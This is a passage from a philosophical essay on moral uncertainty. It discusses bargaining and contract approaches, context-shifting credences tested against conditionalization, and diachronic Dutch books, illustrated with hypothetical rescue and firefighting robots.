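Some philosophers would avoid common units by letting the theories bargain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine each theory as a person with a stake in what the agent does. They use a standard formula from economics, the asymmetric Nash bargaining solution, which selects the option or lottery with the highest product of gains:

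N(a) = (A(a) − d_A)^c(A) × (B(a) − d_B)^c(B)

Here d_A and d_B are the values that each theory assigns to the outcome if the bargainers fail to agree, and the exponents are the credences. Doubling all of a theory's numbers multiplies every product by the same factor, so the choice does not depend on a shared unit. What failing to agree means inside one agent is less clear. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several answers, including a lottery in which each theory's chance of being followed equals the credence in it, and the worst available result under each theory.

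In their example, Jenny chooses whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to work that reduces the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one person and strongly favours giving the money to reduce extinction risk. Common-sense morality strongly opposes the killing and slightly favours giving the money to homeless people.

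| Plan | Utilitarianism | Common sense |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help homeless people | −10 | 10 |

If the theories bargain over each decision separately, they have nothing to trade, and under the formula, Jenny should toss a fair coin both times. Each plan then has a one in four chance, so the average under each theory is 0. Jenny might kill someone and fund the homeless, which is far worse under both theories than the compromise in the second row.

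If the theories bargain over both decisions at once, each can concede the issue on which it has less at stake. With the disagreement values set at −10, the compromise has a product of √19 × √19 = 19, compared with 10 for the two coin tosses, so Jenny takes the compromise.

More generally, bargaining over whole plans never selects a dominated plan from which every theory gains, since a plan better under every theory would have a higher product. Bargaining decision by decision has no such guarantee, because the formula in effect weights each theory by its credence divided by its gain, which can differ between decisions. With disagreement values of 0, it too has our robot choose R and R′, worth 6.6 under each theory, because the effective weight on A falls from about 0.76 in the morning to about 0.24 in the afternoon.

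The answer depends on how much of the agent's life the bargain covers, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the problem of small worlds. They say that maximizing expected choiceworthiness has no direct analogue of the problem, provided the theories agree that the issues are separable. That is right for an agent with fixed exchange rates but not for one that rescales in each decision, as the robot's two compromises show. The problem was one reason they tentatively ranked bargaining below at least one version of expected choiceworthiness in their 2019 draft. The published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, leaves open which approach is better.

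### Property rights and contracts

In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd gives each theory's imaginary representative a share of the agent's money and time, in proportion to the agent's credence in the theory. The representatives can spend their shares as they like or make contracts with each other. The agent should do whatever the representatives would do in equilibrium.

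Lloyd applies this to two linked decisions. An agent with equal credences in two theories has 100 units to spend now on goods D and E, and will have another 100 to spend later on E and F. The first theory values each unit of D at 10, E at 2 and F at 1. The second values D at 1, E at 2 and F at 10. If the theories' representatives act separately, the first buys 50 units of D now and 50 of E later, while the second buys 50 of E now and 50 of F later. The total value under each theory is then 750, but it would be 1,100 if they agreed to spend everything on D now and on F later.

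Lloyd uses a rule called Position Maximin to decide which contract the representatives sign. The rule excludes contracts that are dominated or that leave any representative worse off than it would be without a deal. From the rest, it selects the contract whose lowest position in any representative's ranking is highest. Because the rule uses rankings, it can include theories that do not evaluate lotteries by their average value, which the Nash formula cannot handle.

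Dividing resources without contracts can waste all of them. In an example from *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant 2025), Jane is torn between total utilitarianism, which favours funding more births, and anti-natalism, which favours funding fewer. If she gives half of her savings to a fertility programme and half to contraception, the effects cancel out and the money does no good under either theory. Giving everything to malaria nets would score 3 under each theory, compared with 10 for the programme that theory ranks highest. With the half-and-half split as the disagreement point, the Nash formula allocates all the money to the nets. Jane's split resembles an extreme shift in credence, in which she is certain of utilitarianism when she spends the first half of the money and of anti-natalism when she spends the second.

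The two choices can involve different resources. In the Happier Lives Institute's *Wheeling and dealing*, a diner has a 40 per cent credence in a theory that forbids eating factory-farmed meat and a 60 per cent credence in a consequentialist theory that permits it. The diner orders the salad and, in exchange, might later do more of the charity work that the consequentialist theory favours.

### What the agent has to foresee and honour

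A contract avoids dominated plans only among the choices it covers, so the agent needs some idea of what choices are coming. Plans multiply quickly as decisions are added, so twenty decisions with two options each allow 1,048,576 plans. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that planning for every decision at once is completely impractical. It would be especially hard for our robot in the morning, when its credences shift because it has little time to calculate.

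Contracts can cover choices that may never arise. In another of Lloyd's examples, an agent has 100 units to spend now and a 20 per cent chance of getting 100 more. The first representative fears that the second would spend its share of any later money disastrously, so it gives up its preferred purchase now in return for a promise that about 75 of the later units will go to something it approves of. The contract raises the expected value from 0 to about 36 under the first theory and from 100 to about 115 under the second.

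But Lloyd does not think the agent should always keep such promises. If the extra money arrives, the agent should follow the contract that the representatives would have signed had they known it was coming, which sets aside only about 55 units for the first theory's purpose. Lloyd argues that past ignorance should not govern present choices. Yet following the original contract now and the revised one later has an expected value of about −33 under the first theory, which is worse than having no contract. The plan is not dominated, since its expected value under the second theory is about 143. But if the first representative could foresee the revision, it would have no reason to sign.

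Lloyd similarly says that if the agent loses much of its credence in a theory between the two decisions, that theory's claims under earlier contracts should weaken. This is sensible when the agent has learned something that counts against the theory, but when its credences merely change with context, weakening the claims removes the contracts' protection when the agent most needs it. Suppose the credence in Lloyd's first theory is 0.2 when the agent chooses between D and E, and 0.8 when it chooses between E and F. If the representatives expect their contracts to lapse and so sign none, the agent buys 20 units of D, 160 of E and 20 of F. The total under each theory is 540, less than half of the 1,100 available. A contract that ignored credence changes that reflect no moral evidence would preserve the full 1,100.

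The agent may also be able to turn a contract into fixed weights. Any weight on utilitarianism between 0.05 and 0.95, with the rest on common sense, would lead Jenny to the compromise plan, and she could then make each decision separately without remembering the other. For the robot, the range is 3/13 to 10/13, so its starting credences of 0.5 would work if it kept them in both emergencies.

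## When a change of context is evidence

The rescue robot would avoid its dominated plan by keeping credences of 0.5 in both emergencies. But that would be the wrong policy if the kind of emergency it met were evidence about which theory is right. Someone who defends shifting credences can therefore reply that the robot is learning from evidence when its credences shift.

The reply works under an exact condition. The agent must start with a single set of prior credences that covers both the theories and the contexts. Its credence in each theory T, in each context k, must then equal its prior credence in T conditional on k:

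c_k(T) = c(T | k)

### Two tests

Suppose the agent is sure that it will meet exactly one of the contexts and will know which. If we average its credences in T over the contexts, weighting each by how probable the agent thought that context was, we get back the prior, as in the example of the barometer:

Σₖ c(k) × c(T | k) = Σₖ c(T and k) = c(T)

The first test is therefore that if one context would lower the agent's credence in a theory, some other context must raise it. The second test is that the agent has only one credence in a theory within a context, since c(T | k) does not depend on the action the agent is evaluating.

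The firefighting robot fails the second test when prod gives it credences of 0.13 and 0.60 in utilitarianism for two rooms in the same corridor. A simpler robot could pass by using 0.13 for both rooms whenever it was short of time, but it might still fail the first test. Even if it were otherwise certain of utilitarianism, its credences could average 0.60 only if it expected to be short of time on at most 46 per cent of occasions.

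We can also work out what a shortage of time would have to show. By Bayes' theorem,

c(T | k) = α × c(k | T) × c(T)

where α again makes the credences add up to 1. This is prod's formula with c(k | T), the probability of the context if the theory is right, in place of the contextual feature. In the hospital, the feature was 0.1 for utilitarianism and 1 for deontology. For the shift to be learning, a shortage of time would have to be ten times as probable if deontology is right as if utilitarianism is.

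Suppose the two probabilities are 0.5 and 0.05. Then having plenty of time is evidence for utilitarianism, and should raise the robot's credence in it from 0.60 to 0.74. But prod leaves the credence at 0.60, because no feature is below 1 when the robot has plenty of time.

An agent can pass both tests without learning anything. If its credence in a theory were always 0.8 on odd dates and 0.2 on even ones, its average credence could easily match a prior of 0.5. We could even construct a prior that would produce those credences, but that prior would treat the date as evidence about morality. So failing a test shows that a shift is not learning, but when an agent passes both, we still have to ask why the context should be more probable if one theory is right.

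### The two emergencies as evidence

Suppose the rescue robot will face only one of its two emergencies, and which one it faces is evidence about whether theory A or theory B is right. The rushed emergency, where the robot chooses between P and Q, has a probability of 0.8 if theory A is right and 0.2 if theory B is right. Otherwise the robot faces the unfamiliar emergency, where it chooses between P′ and Q′.

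The robot has a prior credence of 0.5 in each theory. In the rushed emergency, its credence in A rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8, and in the unfamiliar one it falls to 0.2. These are the credences it had before, so it makes the same choices, P and Q′. But the plans now compare differently:

| Plan | Expected value if A is right | Expected value if B is right |
|---|---|---|
| P if rushed, P′ if unfamiliar | 4.4 | 0 |
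| P if rushed, Q′ if unfamiliar (the robot's policy) | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Q if rushed, P′ if unfamiliar | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Q if rushed, Q′ if unfamiliar | 0 | 4.4 |

If A is right, the robot has a 0.8 chance of meeting the rushed emergency and getting 3, for an expected value of 2.4, while the plan of Q and P′ has only a 0.2 chance of getting 10, for an expected value of 2.0. Q is worth 10 if B is right, but the robot is most likely to be offered Q when B is wrong. The robot's plan now dominates the plan of Q and P′, which used to dominate it.

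The margin is small, however. Let r be the probability that the robot meets the emergency that points to the right theory. Shifting is worth 3r and the alternative is worth 10(1 − r), so shifting is better only if r is above 10/13, or about 0.77. If the robot believes that r is 0.8 but it is 0.7, the robot will shift and get 2.1 on average, whereas the alternative would have given it 3.0.

These figures use the probability of each emergency given that a theory is right. If A is right, the rushed emergency has a probability of 0.8. The robot thinks the two emergencies are equally likely, but its 0.5 partly reflects the possibility that A is wrong, so it should not be used to calculate what a plan is worth if A is right. Using it would value the robot's policy at 1.5 under A and the alternative at 5.

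In the original example, the robot met both emergencies on the same day. Suppose each is separate evidence, as strong as before. After the rushed morning, the robot's credence in A is 0.8. The unfamiliar afternoon is equally strong evidence for B, so the credence returns to 0.5 and the robot picks P′. No other plan dominates P and P′.

With prod, the afternoon credence is 0.2 because the function starts again from the survey each time and does not use what happened in the morning. An agent that has learned something still knows it in the next context. If a credence reverts when the context changes, without new evidence, the earlier credence was probably not a response to evidence.

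### Contexts that somebody else chooses

Now suppose an adversary picks the emergency by tossing a coin. Each emergency has a probability of 0.5 whichever theory is right, so neither is evidence, and conditionalization keeps the credences at 0.5. If the robot still moves to 0.8 and 0.2, its policy is worth 1.5 under each theory. The plan of Q and P′ is worth 5 under each, so it again dominates the policy.

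The robot's policy is dominated if the adversary chooses the rushed emergency with any fixed probability between 3/13 and 10/13, so the coin does not have to be fair. Outside that range, Q and P′ no longer beat the policy under both theories, but the comparison by the robot's prior credences is still 5 to 1.5.

The trader supplies the robot's connection to a larger computer. When the trader cuts the connection, the robot may learn something about the trader's plans, but it learns nothing about whether utilitarianism is right.

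Statisticians have studied the same mistake in simpler settings. In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2014) discuss the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a prize is behind one of three doors. The player picks door 1, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat. A player who only crosses off door 3 will think that doors 1 and 2 are equally likely. But the host had to open door 3 if the prize was behind door 2, and could have opened either door 2 or door 3 if it was behind door 1. If he would have chosen between them at random, door 2 now has a probability of 2/3. They explain that conditioning gives the right answer once the player takes account of the host's procedure, though it is not always clear what probabilities to assign to that procedure.

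A robot that doesn't know how its contexts arise might do best to ignore them. In our example, the robot loses 0.4 (the difference between 2.4 and 2.0) if it wrongly ignores the context, but 3.5 if it wrongly trusts a context that the adversary chose. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2007) treats ignoring an observation as a form of conditioning, with every possible observation in one group.

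### What else might the agent have learned?

Whether a trader can exploit an agent also depends on evidence the agent never receives. Gallow shows this in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* with an imaginary psychology experiment. A room contains one object, which is a green cube, a green sphere or a blue sphere. Participants will go in and learn something about the object's colour or its shape, but not both. A trustworthy friend who has already been inside tells them which two things they might learn.

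Suppose Ann hears that she will learn either that the object is green or that it is blue. Ben hears that he will learn either that it is green or that it is spherical. Both think the three objects equally likely. Both go in, learn that the object is green, and raise their credence that it is a green sphere from 1/3 to 1/2.

Ann and Ben had the same prior credences, learned the same fact and responded in the same way, but only Ben faces a sure loss. A trader could not have planned to profit from Ann, because her credence would have fallen to 0 if the object had been blue. Ben's credence would still have risen to 1/2 if he had instead learned that the object was spherical, so a trader can exploit him in the same way as the agent that would learn only that its situation was rushed or only that it was novel.

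Gallow concludes that the Dutch book argument conflicts with conditionalization, the rule it is meant to support. As usually stated, conditionalization depends only on the agent's prior credences and what the agent actually learned. Some philosophers therefore accept the restriction to exclusive pieces of evidence, while others, including Christensen, deny that being exploitable over time is irrational.

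Ben also fails the averaging test, and changing his prior doesn't help. If he raises his credence in the green sphere to 1/2 before going in, because he knows it will end up at that value, conditionalizing will take it to 2/3. If he starts at 2/3, it will go to 4/5.

Ben would do better to consider how likely he was to learn that the object was green. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) gives a similar example with a die. Someone rolls it and truthfully announces either that the result is between 1 and 4 or that it is between 3 and 6, choosing at random if it is 3 or 4. After we hear "between 1 and 4", the probability of a 1 is 1/3 and that of a 3 is 1/6, rather than 1/4 each, because a 1 always leads to this announcement and a 3 does so only half the time. If Ben was equally likely to learn either fact about a green sphere, the same reasoning keeps his credence in it at 1/3, and the trader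 gains nothing. *Safe Probability* (2016) calls standard conditioning inherently unsafe for anyone who does not know whether the alternatives exclude one another.

Designers can make a robot's contexts mutually exclusive by having it record, in every decision, whether each factor is present. But a robot that reacts only when a factor appears must also treat the factor's absence as evidence. Suppose an unexpected option turns up in one decision in ten and lowers the robot's credence in theory B from 0.5 to 0.2. In the other nine decisions, its credence should rise to about 0.53.

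Imprecise measurements are harder to deal with because their possible results can overlap. A robot might learn that it has between 40 and 60 seconds left, but if it had slightly more time left, it would have learned that it had between 45 and 65. Gallow discusses a similar example from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, in which someone glimpses an unmarked clock from far away and learns only roughly where its hand is pointing.

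### Evidence about which theory is right

If moral truths hold in every possible world, utilitarianism is right in all of them or in none. We then can't compare how often a context occurs in worlds where utilitarianism is right with how often it occurs in worlds where it is wrong, so it is hard to see how the context could be more probable if utilitarianism is right.

Vallinder avoids this problem by spreading an agent's credence over pairs of a possible world and a moral theory. An agent can then have one credence in a shortage of time given utilitarianism and another given deontology, even though one of the theories is necessarily false. This makes it possible to describe a connection between the shortage and which theory is true, but the agent still needs a reason to believe that the connection exists.

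Other people's opinions could give the robot a reason to change its credence. Suppose it trusts the hospital's nurses, and thinks they would tell it to put the patient first with probability 0.9 if deontology is right and 0.3 if utilitarianism is right. If they do, its credence in utilitarianism should fall from 0.60 to 0.33 and stay there when it leaves the hospital. Vallinder notes that it is hard to check whether someone is a moral expert, because they lack the kind of track record a weather forecaster has. But the robot can treat the nurses' opinion as evidence without adopting it.

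Feelings might be evidence too. If someone believes that guilt is a sign of wrongdoing, feeling guilty should raise their credence that they did something wrong, unless they were already sure they would feel guilty. If they think guilt merely makes people obedient, feeling it should not raise that credence. Similarly, if someone knows that every emergency makes duty seem more important than consequences, they learn nothing when it happens again, so their credence in utilitarianism should not fall.

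Vallinder also suggests judging moral theories by their records. Jeremy Bentham used utilitarianism to argue for equal rights for women and for decriminalizing homosexual acts, while Immanuel Kant held that it was permissible to kill children born outside marriage. If we are confident that Bentham was right and Kant wrong, we have some evidence for utilitarianism. But the examples may be selective, or may reflect the two men's temperaments more than their theories, and in any case this evidence does not change with context.

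A context can also present a case that the agent has never thought about. In an example by Judith Jarvis Thomson, you wake up connected to an unconscious violinist, who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Before hearing this story, most people have no credence about whether it is permissible to disconnect him, so they have no credence to update by conditionalization. Vallinder calls this awareness growth. It can lead someone to reject a theory, as when a utilitarian first hears of a surgeon who could save five patients by killing a healthy person for their organs, and decides that the killing would be wrong.

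The rules for awareness growth are looser than conditionalization. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø propose that the agent should keep the ratios between its old credences. If the robot has credences of 0.6 and 0.4 in two theories and then gives 0.2 to a third that it had never considered, the old credences become 0.48 and 0.32. Even this rule may be too strict. Orri Stefánsson and Katie Steele describe a person who sees their partner, supposedly working late, enter their best friend's house. The person suspects an affair until someone suggests that the partner and friend may be planning a surprise party. It seems reasonable for the person's credence in an affair to fall by a larger proportion than their credence that the partner is overworked.

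So the averaging test cannot rule out a shift that comes from a genuinely new thought. This partly supports Szabo and Modgil's view that novel situations should reduce confidence in moral rules. But if an adjustment function always lowers the weight of rules in novel situations, novelty is already a kind of context that the robot expects to meet. The robot can assign it a probability, so the test applies. A case is also new only once, so after a robot has realized that the ban on vehicles in the park should not stop an ambulance, it should remember this in familiar situations too.

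### Evidence about what people value

If credences are shares of a population, context might matter because it determines whose opinions count. Suppose a country has two regions with equal populations. In the north, 80 per cent of people hold theory A and the rest hold theory B, while in the south the figures are reversed. A robot that uses local shares has a credence in A of 0.8 in the north and 0.2 in the south. The average is 0.5, which is the national share, so the robot passes both tests.

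When a robot that doesn't know where it has landed finds out, it learns which region's opinions apply. But a robot that travels from north to south on a known route learns nothing about anyone's opinions. It already had the figures for both regions, and now uses the southern one. This is not incoherent, because the share of northerners who hold A and the share of southerners who hold A are separate quantities.

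Local shares can still lead to a dominated plan. If the robot chooses between P and Q in the north and between P′ and Q′ in the south, it again picks P and Q′, although Q and P′ together are better under both theories. Whether this is a problem depends on whether people care about what happens in the other region. If northerners care only about the north, most of them are glad that the robot picked P. But if A and B are impartial theories, like most forms of utilitarianism, their supporters in both regions would prefer Q and P′. Local shares are therefore better suited to local customs than to theories about what is good for everyone.

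In other cases, the robot may not know what people nearby think. A hospital's published policy on whom to rescue first could then be evidence of local opinion, and the robot should adjust its estimate of the share. A shortage of time would not be such evidence.

### Evidence about the robot's own calculations

A shortage of time does show that the robot's calculations may be wrong. A standard method corrects the figures without changing the credences.

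Suppose a theory would assign rooms like this one an average choiceworthiness of m, if the robot knew all the facts. The robot makes a rough calculation and gets e. If its calculations are unreliable, it should expect the true figure to lie closer to the average than e does:

corrected estimate = r × e + (1 − r) × m

Here r is the reliability of the calculation, from 0 to 1. In the standard case, where the true figures and the errors both follow bell curves, r is the variance of the true figures divided by the sum of the two variances. If the errors have nine times the variance of the true figures, r is 0.1.

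We can apply this to the second version of the hospital case, where both theories favoured the insulin room but prod sent the robot to the patient. Szabo and Modgil's features of 0.1 and 1 become reliabilities. The two-level theory's figure for the patient's room has a reliability of 1 because it comes from a rule, and the other three figures have a reliability of 0.1. If m is 0 throughout, the results are:

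| | Insulin room, calculated | Insulin room, corrected | Patient's room, calculated | Patient's room, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism (credence 0.6) | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism (credence 0.4) | 4 | 0.4 | 3 | 3 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | 2.2 | 0.22 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The robot still goes to the patient, but that choice no longer goes against both theories. Two-level utilitarianism now favours the patient's room by 3 to 0.4, while act utilitarianism favours the insulin room by only 0.1 to 0.

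This method also does not require comparing levels between theories. Subtracting 3 from both of the two-level theory's numbers changed the choice under prod. Here, the subtraction also lowers that theory's average to −3. The corrected figures become −2.6 for the insulin room and 0 for the patient's room, so the gap is still 2.6 and the robot makes the same choice. Because the credences stay fixed, the proof about fixed weights applies to the corrected figures, so the robot will not choose a plan that is dominated according to its best estimates.

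The result depends on the average. If m were above about 2.7 for every figure, the robot would go to the insulin room, which could be reasonable if past emergencies had shown that rooms full of scarce medicine were usually worth saving. Designers would need to take the averages from records of such emergencies, and perhaps use a different average for each kind of room.

This robot is harder for a trader to exploit. In the round trip between the rooms, we assumed that the larger computer would confirm the robot's forecast about the blockade. The corrected figures would then return to the calculated ones, and the robot would pay to move back to the insulin room. But before the longer calculation, the robot expects each new figure, on average, to equal the corrected figure it already has, so a trader who knows no more than the robot can't count on a second fee. If the trader later cuts the connection,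 the robot should keep the better forecast, so it has no reason to swap again.

### When supporters of the theories expect different things

The weights should also change when a machine acts for several people who disagree about the facts, even though the context is not evidence about morality.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two people, or principals, who choose a policy for a shared machine before it makes any observations. They have different goals and beliefs about what will happen. Each knows the other's beliefs but doesn't want to change their own. They want a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no other policy would be better for one of them, by that person's own beliefs, without being worse for the other.

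Critch proves that a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if, for some pair of starting weights, it maximizes a weighted total at every step. The weight on each principal's goals is

starting weight × probability that the principal gave to the machine's observations so far

The machine gives more weight to the goals of whichever principal predicted its observations better. It also uses each principal's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that principal.

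The proof treats the machine as a single agent that is unsure how an imaginary coin landed. If it landed heads, the first principal is right about the facts and the machine should pursue that principal's goals. If it landed tails, the same is true of the second principal. The starting weights are the chances of heads and tails. Maximizing the weighted sum of the two principals' expected utilities is then the same as maximizing this agent's expected utility. The agent updates its credence about the coin after each observation, so the weights change according to Bayes' theorem.

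Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, illustrate the result with a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. If the robot gives all of a red cake to Alice and all of a green one to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an equal split. If the robot starts with equal weights on Alice's and Bob's values, seeing a red cake moves the weights to 0.9 and 0.1, so the robot gives Alice the whole cake. No fixed weights would lead the robot to give all of a red cake to Alice and all of a green one to Bob.

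Our two emergencies have the same structure. If supporters of A give the rushed emergency a probability of 0.8 and supporters of B give it 0.2, weights that start equal become 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B when it occurs. The robot's choices of P and Q′ are then Pareto-optimal. If the supporters share the same beliefs, the weights stay fixed, as in the economist John Harsanyi's earlier theorem.

But a policy that both principals welcome may be bad for both. Suppose the cake is in fact equally likely to be red or green. Alice and Bob then each get a whole cake half the time. This is worth 15 on average to each of them, while sharing would have given each 20. Each agreed to the bet only because they thought the other was wrong.

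The shift in weights can also become extreme. Suppose the robot divides a series of cakes, and Alice and Bob each keep their own prediction the same for every cake and treat the cakes as independent. After two red cakes, Alice has 81 times as much weight as Bob. That may be fair between two people who agreed to bet, but it is harder to defend between moral theories, because someone can be bad at predicting events and still be right about what matters.

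Critch notes that we could take the imaginary coin literally, as if observing the world could show which goals are correct. Someone whose values shifted in this way might feel they were discovering the answer to a moral question. But Critch calls the coin a fiction, and it connects facts and values even when neither principal thinks they are connected. He also warns that people may have an incentive to misreport their beliefs to the machine.

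The theorem therefore justifies a shift only where supporters of the theories disagree about what will happen. In the hospital, utilitarians and deontologists have no obvious reason to disagree about how often a robot will be short of time, so a shortage should leave the weights at 0.6 and 0.4. If they disagreed about how long the blockade would last, news of a ceasefire could change the weights.

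## Whether an exploitable agent is irrational

An agent whose moral credences shift without new evidence can lose money to a trader, but this does not prove that the agent is irrational. Philosophers have debated a similar case, in which a person's confidence in an ordinary fact changes with how much depends on it.

### Credences that vary with the stakes

Suppose you see your colleague Constance walk into the office. You would bet a dollar that she is there, but not your life. Some philosophers explain this by saying that what you know depends on the stakes. If knowledge is something you can safely act on, you lose it when acting on it becomes too risky. The same reasoning seems to apply to evidence and to rational credence.

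In *Shifty Evidence and Shifty Books*, Beddor sets out a Dutch book, some version of which Daniel Greco, Katherine Rubin and Mark Schroeder have each used against this view. You are certain that Constance is in the office. If she is, there is a 50 per cent chance that she parked on Main Street, and if she is not, there is no chance that she did. A bookmaker offers you an even $1 bet that she parked on Main Street, and you accept because it is fair. The bookmaker then offers you a bet that pays a penny if Constance is in the office, but you die if she is not. You refuse, but because the stakes are so high, you are no longer certain that she is there.

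If your credence that she is in the office has fallen to 0.9, your credence that she parked on Main Street is 0.45, and your first bet is now worth 0.45 × $1 − 0.55 × $1 = −10 cents. The bookmaker offers to cancel it for a penny. You agree, and you are a penny poorer wherever she parked.

The standard betting account of credence excludes such cases. As Armendt (2007) explains in *Stake-Invariant Belief*, Ramsey took a definite degree of belief to imply a willingness to bet at the same odds for any stake. Suppose an agent instead values a £1 ticket on some claim at 60p and a £100 ticket on the same claim at only £40. A trader can sell the agent a hundred small tickets for £60 and buy one large ticket from it for £40, making £20 whether or not the claim is true. The agent can avoid this loss by lowering the price it will pay as it buys more tickets.

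A change in the stakes can also be evidence. In one of Armendt's examples, John thinks little about a possible storm until he learns that his sister is out in a small sailboat. If she sails only when the forecast is good, her trip is evidence about the weather. But John's belief is sensitive to the stakes if his confidence changes just because a storm would now matter to him.

Armendt (2018), in *Deliberation and Pragmatic Belief*, suspects that people do have stake-sensitive beliefs, and that these are often irrational. A possible exception is a belief about what you are about to do, which can reasonably grow stronger as the action looks better to you. This exception does not cover a credence in utilitarianism, because that is not a belief about what you are about to do.

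### A comparison with forgetting

Beddor defends stake-sensitive evidence by changing one step in the story. After you accept the parking bet, the bookmaker gives you water from the Lethe, the mythical Greek river of forgetfulness, and you forget seeing Constance. The bet now looks risky, so you pay a penny to cancel it. You have lost the same penny as before, but each decision was reasonable given what you remembered.

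Beddor therefore proposes a narrower principle, that accepting a Dutch book over time is irrational if your evidence stays the same across the bets. If higher stakes take away evidence, as the water does, the principle does not imply that you are irrational in the original story.

A critic might object that you could have foreseen the loss, or that you failed to conditionalize. Beddor replies that both are equally true of someone who drinks the water. It also doesn't matter that in the original story you still remember seeing Constance, since the water could have weakened your memory without erasing it.

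The reply about foresight is less convincing than the others. The parking bet was fair, so it was worth nothing to you on average. If you had known that you would later pay a penny to cancel it, you should have declined it, whether the water or the stakes would be the cause. Once you had taken the bet, though, paying the penny was reasonable in both stories.

Applied to moral credences, the principle implies that the firefighting robot is irrational when it follows a known route. The robot pays 60p for a ticket on utilitarianism and then sells it for 13p, without learning or forgetting anything in between.

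The principle should also imply that an agent is irrational if its credence in utilitarianism is 0.6 under one wording of the question and 0.13 under another. Strictly speaking, this agent has gained evidence, because it has learned which wording the questioner chose. But an agent always learns something between two bets, so if any new evidence could justify the change, the principle would never imply that an agent is irrational. We should therefore read the principle as referring only to evidence that bears on the bets.

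On this reading, the agent in Lewis's book also violates the principle. It learns of an emergency, regards it as irrelevant to a moral theory, and still lowers its credence in the theory from 0.5 to 0.2. Suppose instead that the agent regards an emergency as weak evidence against the theory, so that its credence in the theory given an emergency is 0.4, but it still plans to drop to 0.2 if it learns of one. With a credence of 0.5 in an emergency, it faces a sure loss of 0.5 × 0.2 = 10p on a £1 ticket. The restricted principle doesn't apply to this agent, because the agent's relevant evidence has changed. To criticise it for overreacting, we need a separate standard for responding to evidence, such as conditionalization.

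### An agent designed to shift

The comparison with forgetting fits a machine that loses information, for example by deleting its record of the arguments for utilitarianism to free memory in an emergency. It doesn't fit a robot that uses prod, because that robot stores its starting credences and returns to them when the emergency ends. In the corridor, the robot can work out that its credence in utilitarianism was 0.60 a minute ago, that nothing since then bears on utilitarianism, and that its credence will soon be 0.60 again.

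Someone who has drunk from the Lethe cannot do this. If they found a note in their own handwriting that read "I saw Constance come in, but the water has made me forget", they would regain most of their confidence. The robot always has the equivalent of this note, and prod ignores it.

A defender of stake-sensitive evidence could answer that the robot is not entitled to rely on the note when the stakes are high enough. This might excuse some caution in an emergency, when a mistake would be worse, but it does not excuse a shift caused by a change of wording, which does not affect how bad a mistake would be.

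### Two people, or one person at two times

In *Clever bookies and coherent beliefs* (1991), Christensen questions whether a Dutch book over time shows irrationality, by comparing one person at two times with two people who disagree. Suppose Ruth has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and Omar 0.13. A trader sells Ruth a ticket for 60p that pays £1 if utilitarianism is right, and buys the same kind of ticket from Omar for 13p. Together they lose 47p whether or not utilitarianism is right. But neither is irrational just because the other disagrees, and neither was certain to lose, since Ruth gains 40p if utilitarianism is right and Omar gains 13p if it is wrong.

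The robot lost 47p through the same two trades. If Ruth and Omar's joint loss shows only that they disagree, the robot's loss may show only that its earlier and later credences disagree. We would need a further reason to think one agent must agree with itself over time.

Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, argues that there is no general requirement of this kind, because rationality concerns what an agent thinks and decides at a given moment. One example, adapted from Derek Parfit, is a Russian nobleman who is a fervent leftist at 20 and knows that he will be a fervent rightist in middle age. He will inherit $100,000 at 60. He can sign a contract now that will give $50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and at 60 he can give the other $50,000 to right-wing causes. At 20 he prefers to sign, regardless of what he will do at 60, and at 60 he will prefer to donate, whether or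 not he signed. The two gifts cancel out, so at both ages he would rather make neither than both.

Hedden compares the younger and older man to the players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse than if they had both stayed silent. The rescue robot's two emergencies also fit this pattern. Its credence in theory A is 0.8 in the morning and 0.2 in the afternoon, and it scores the day's plans as follows:

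| Plan | Score by morning credences | Score by afternoon credences |
|---|---|---|
| P and P′ | 10.4 | 2.6 |
| Q and P′ | 10 | 10 |
| P and Q′ (the robot's choices) | 3 | 3 |
| Q and Q′ | 2.6 | 10.4 |

The agent picks P over Q in the morning because P is better by its morning credences, whichever option it picks later. In the afternoon it picks Q′ over P′ because Q′ is better by its afternoon credences, whichever option it picked earlier. But picking Q and then P′ would have been better by both sets of credences than picking P and then Q′.

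We do not call two prisoners irrational for betraying each other, and Hedden thinks we should treat the nobleman the same way. What you rationally ought to do must be something you can do and believe you can do, and it must depend only on your present beliefs and desires. Hedden argues that only your present decisions meet these conditions. At 20, the nobleman cannot make the decision he will face at 60, so he never chooses the whole sequence at once.

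Another of Hedden's examples supports this by showing that sensible preferences can lead to disaster. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them to you one at a time. You want to eat as much as possible, but you will go to hell if you eat infinitely many slices. One more slice never makes the difference between a finite and an infinite number, so you have reason to eat each one, but if you eat them all, you go to hell.

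This defence does not cover a nobleman who believes that he can bind his older self. Deciding on the whole plan is then one of his options at 20, and Hedden agrees that it would be irrational not to take it. Designers can often give a machine this ability, so the defence may be weaker for a machine than for the nobleman. With it, the rescue robot would choose P and P′ in the morning, which is the best plan by its morning credences and is not dominated.

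The defence also does not apply to the firefighting robot in the corridor, which has credences of 0.13 and 0.60 in the same claim at the same moment. Hedden argues that some incoherent credences would not make an agent exploitable, and that we may have to accept some rules of coherence simply because they are plausible. Irrationality and exploitability could therefore each occur without the other.

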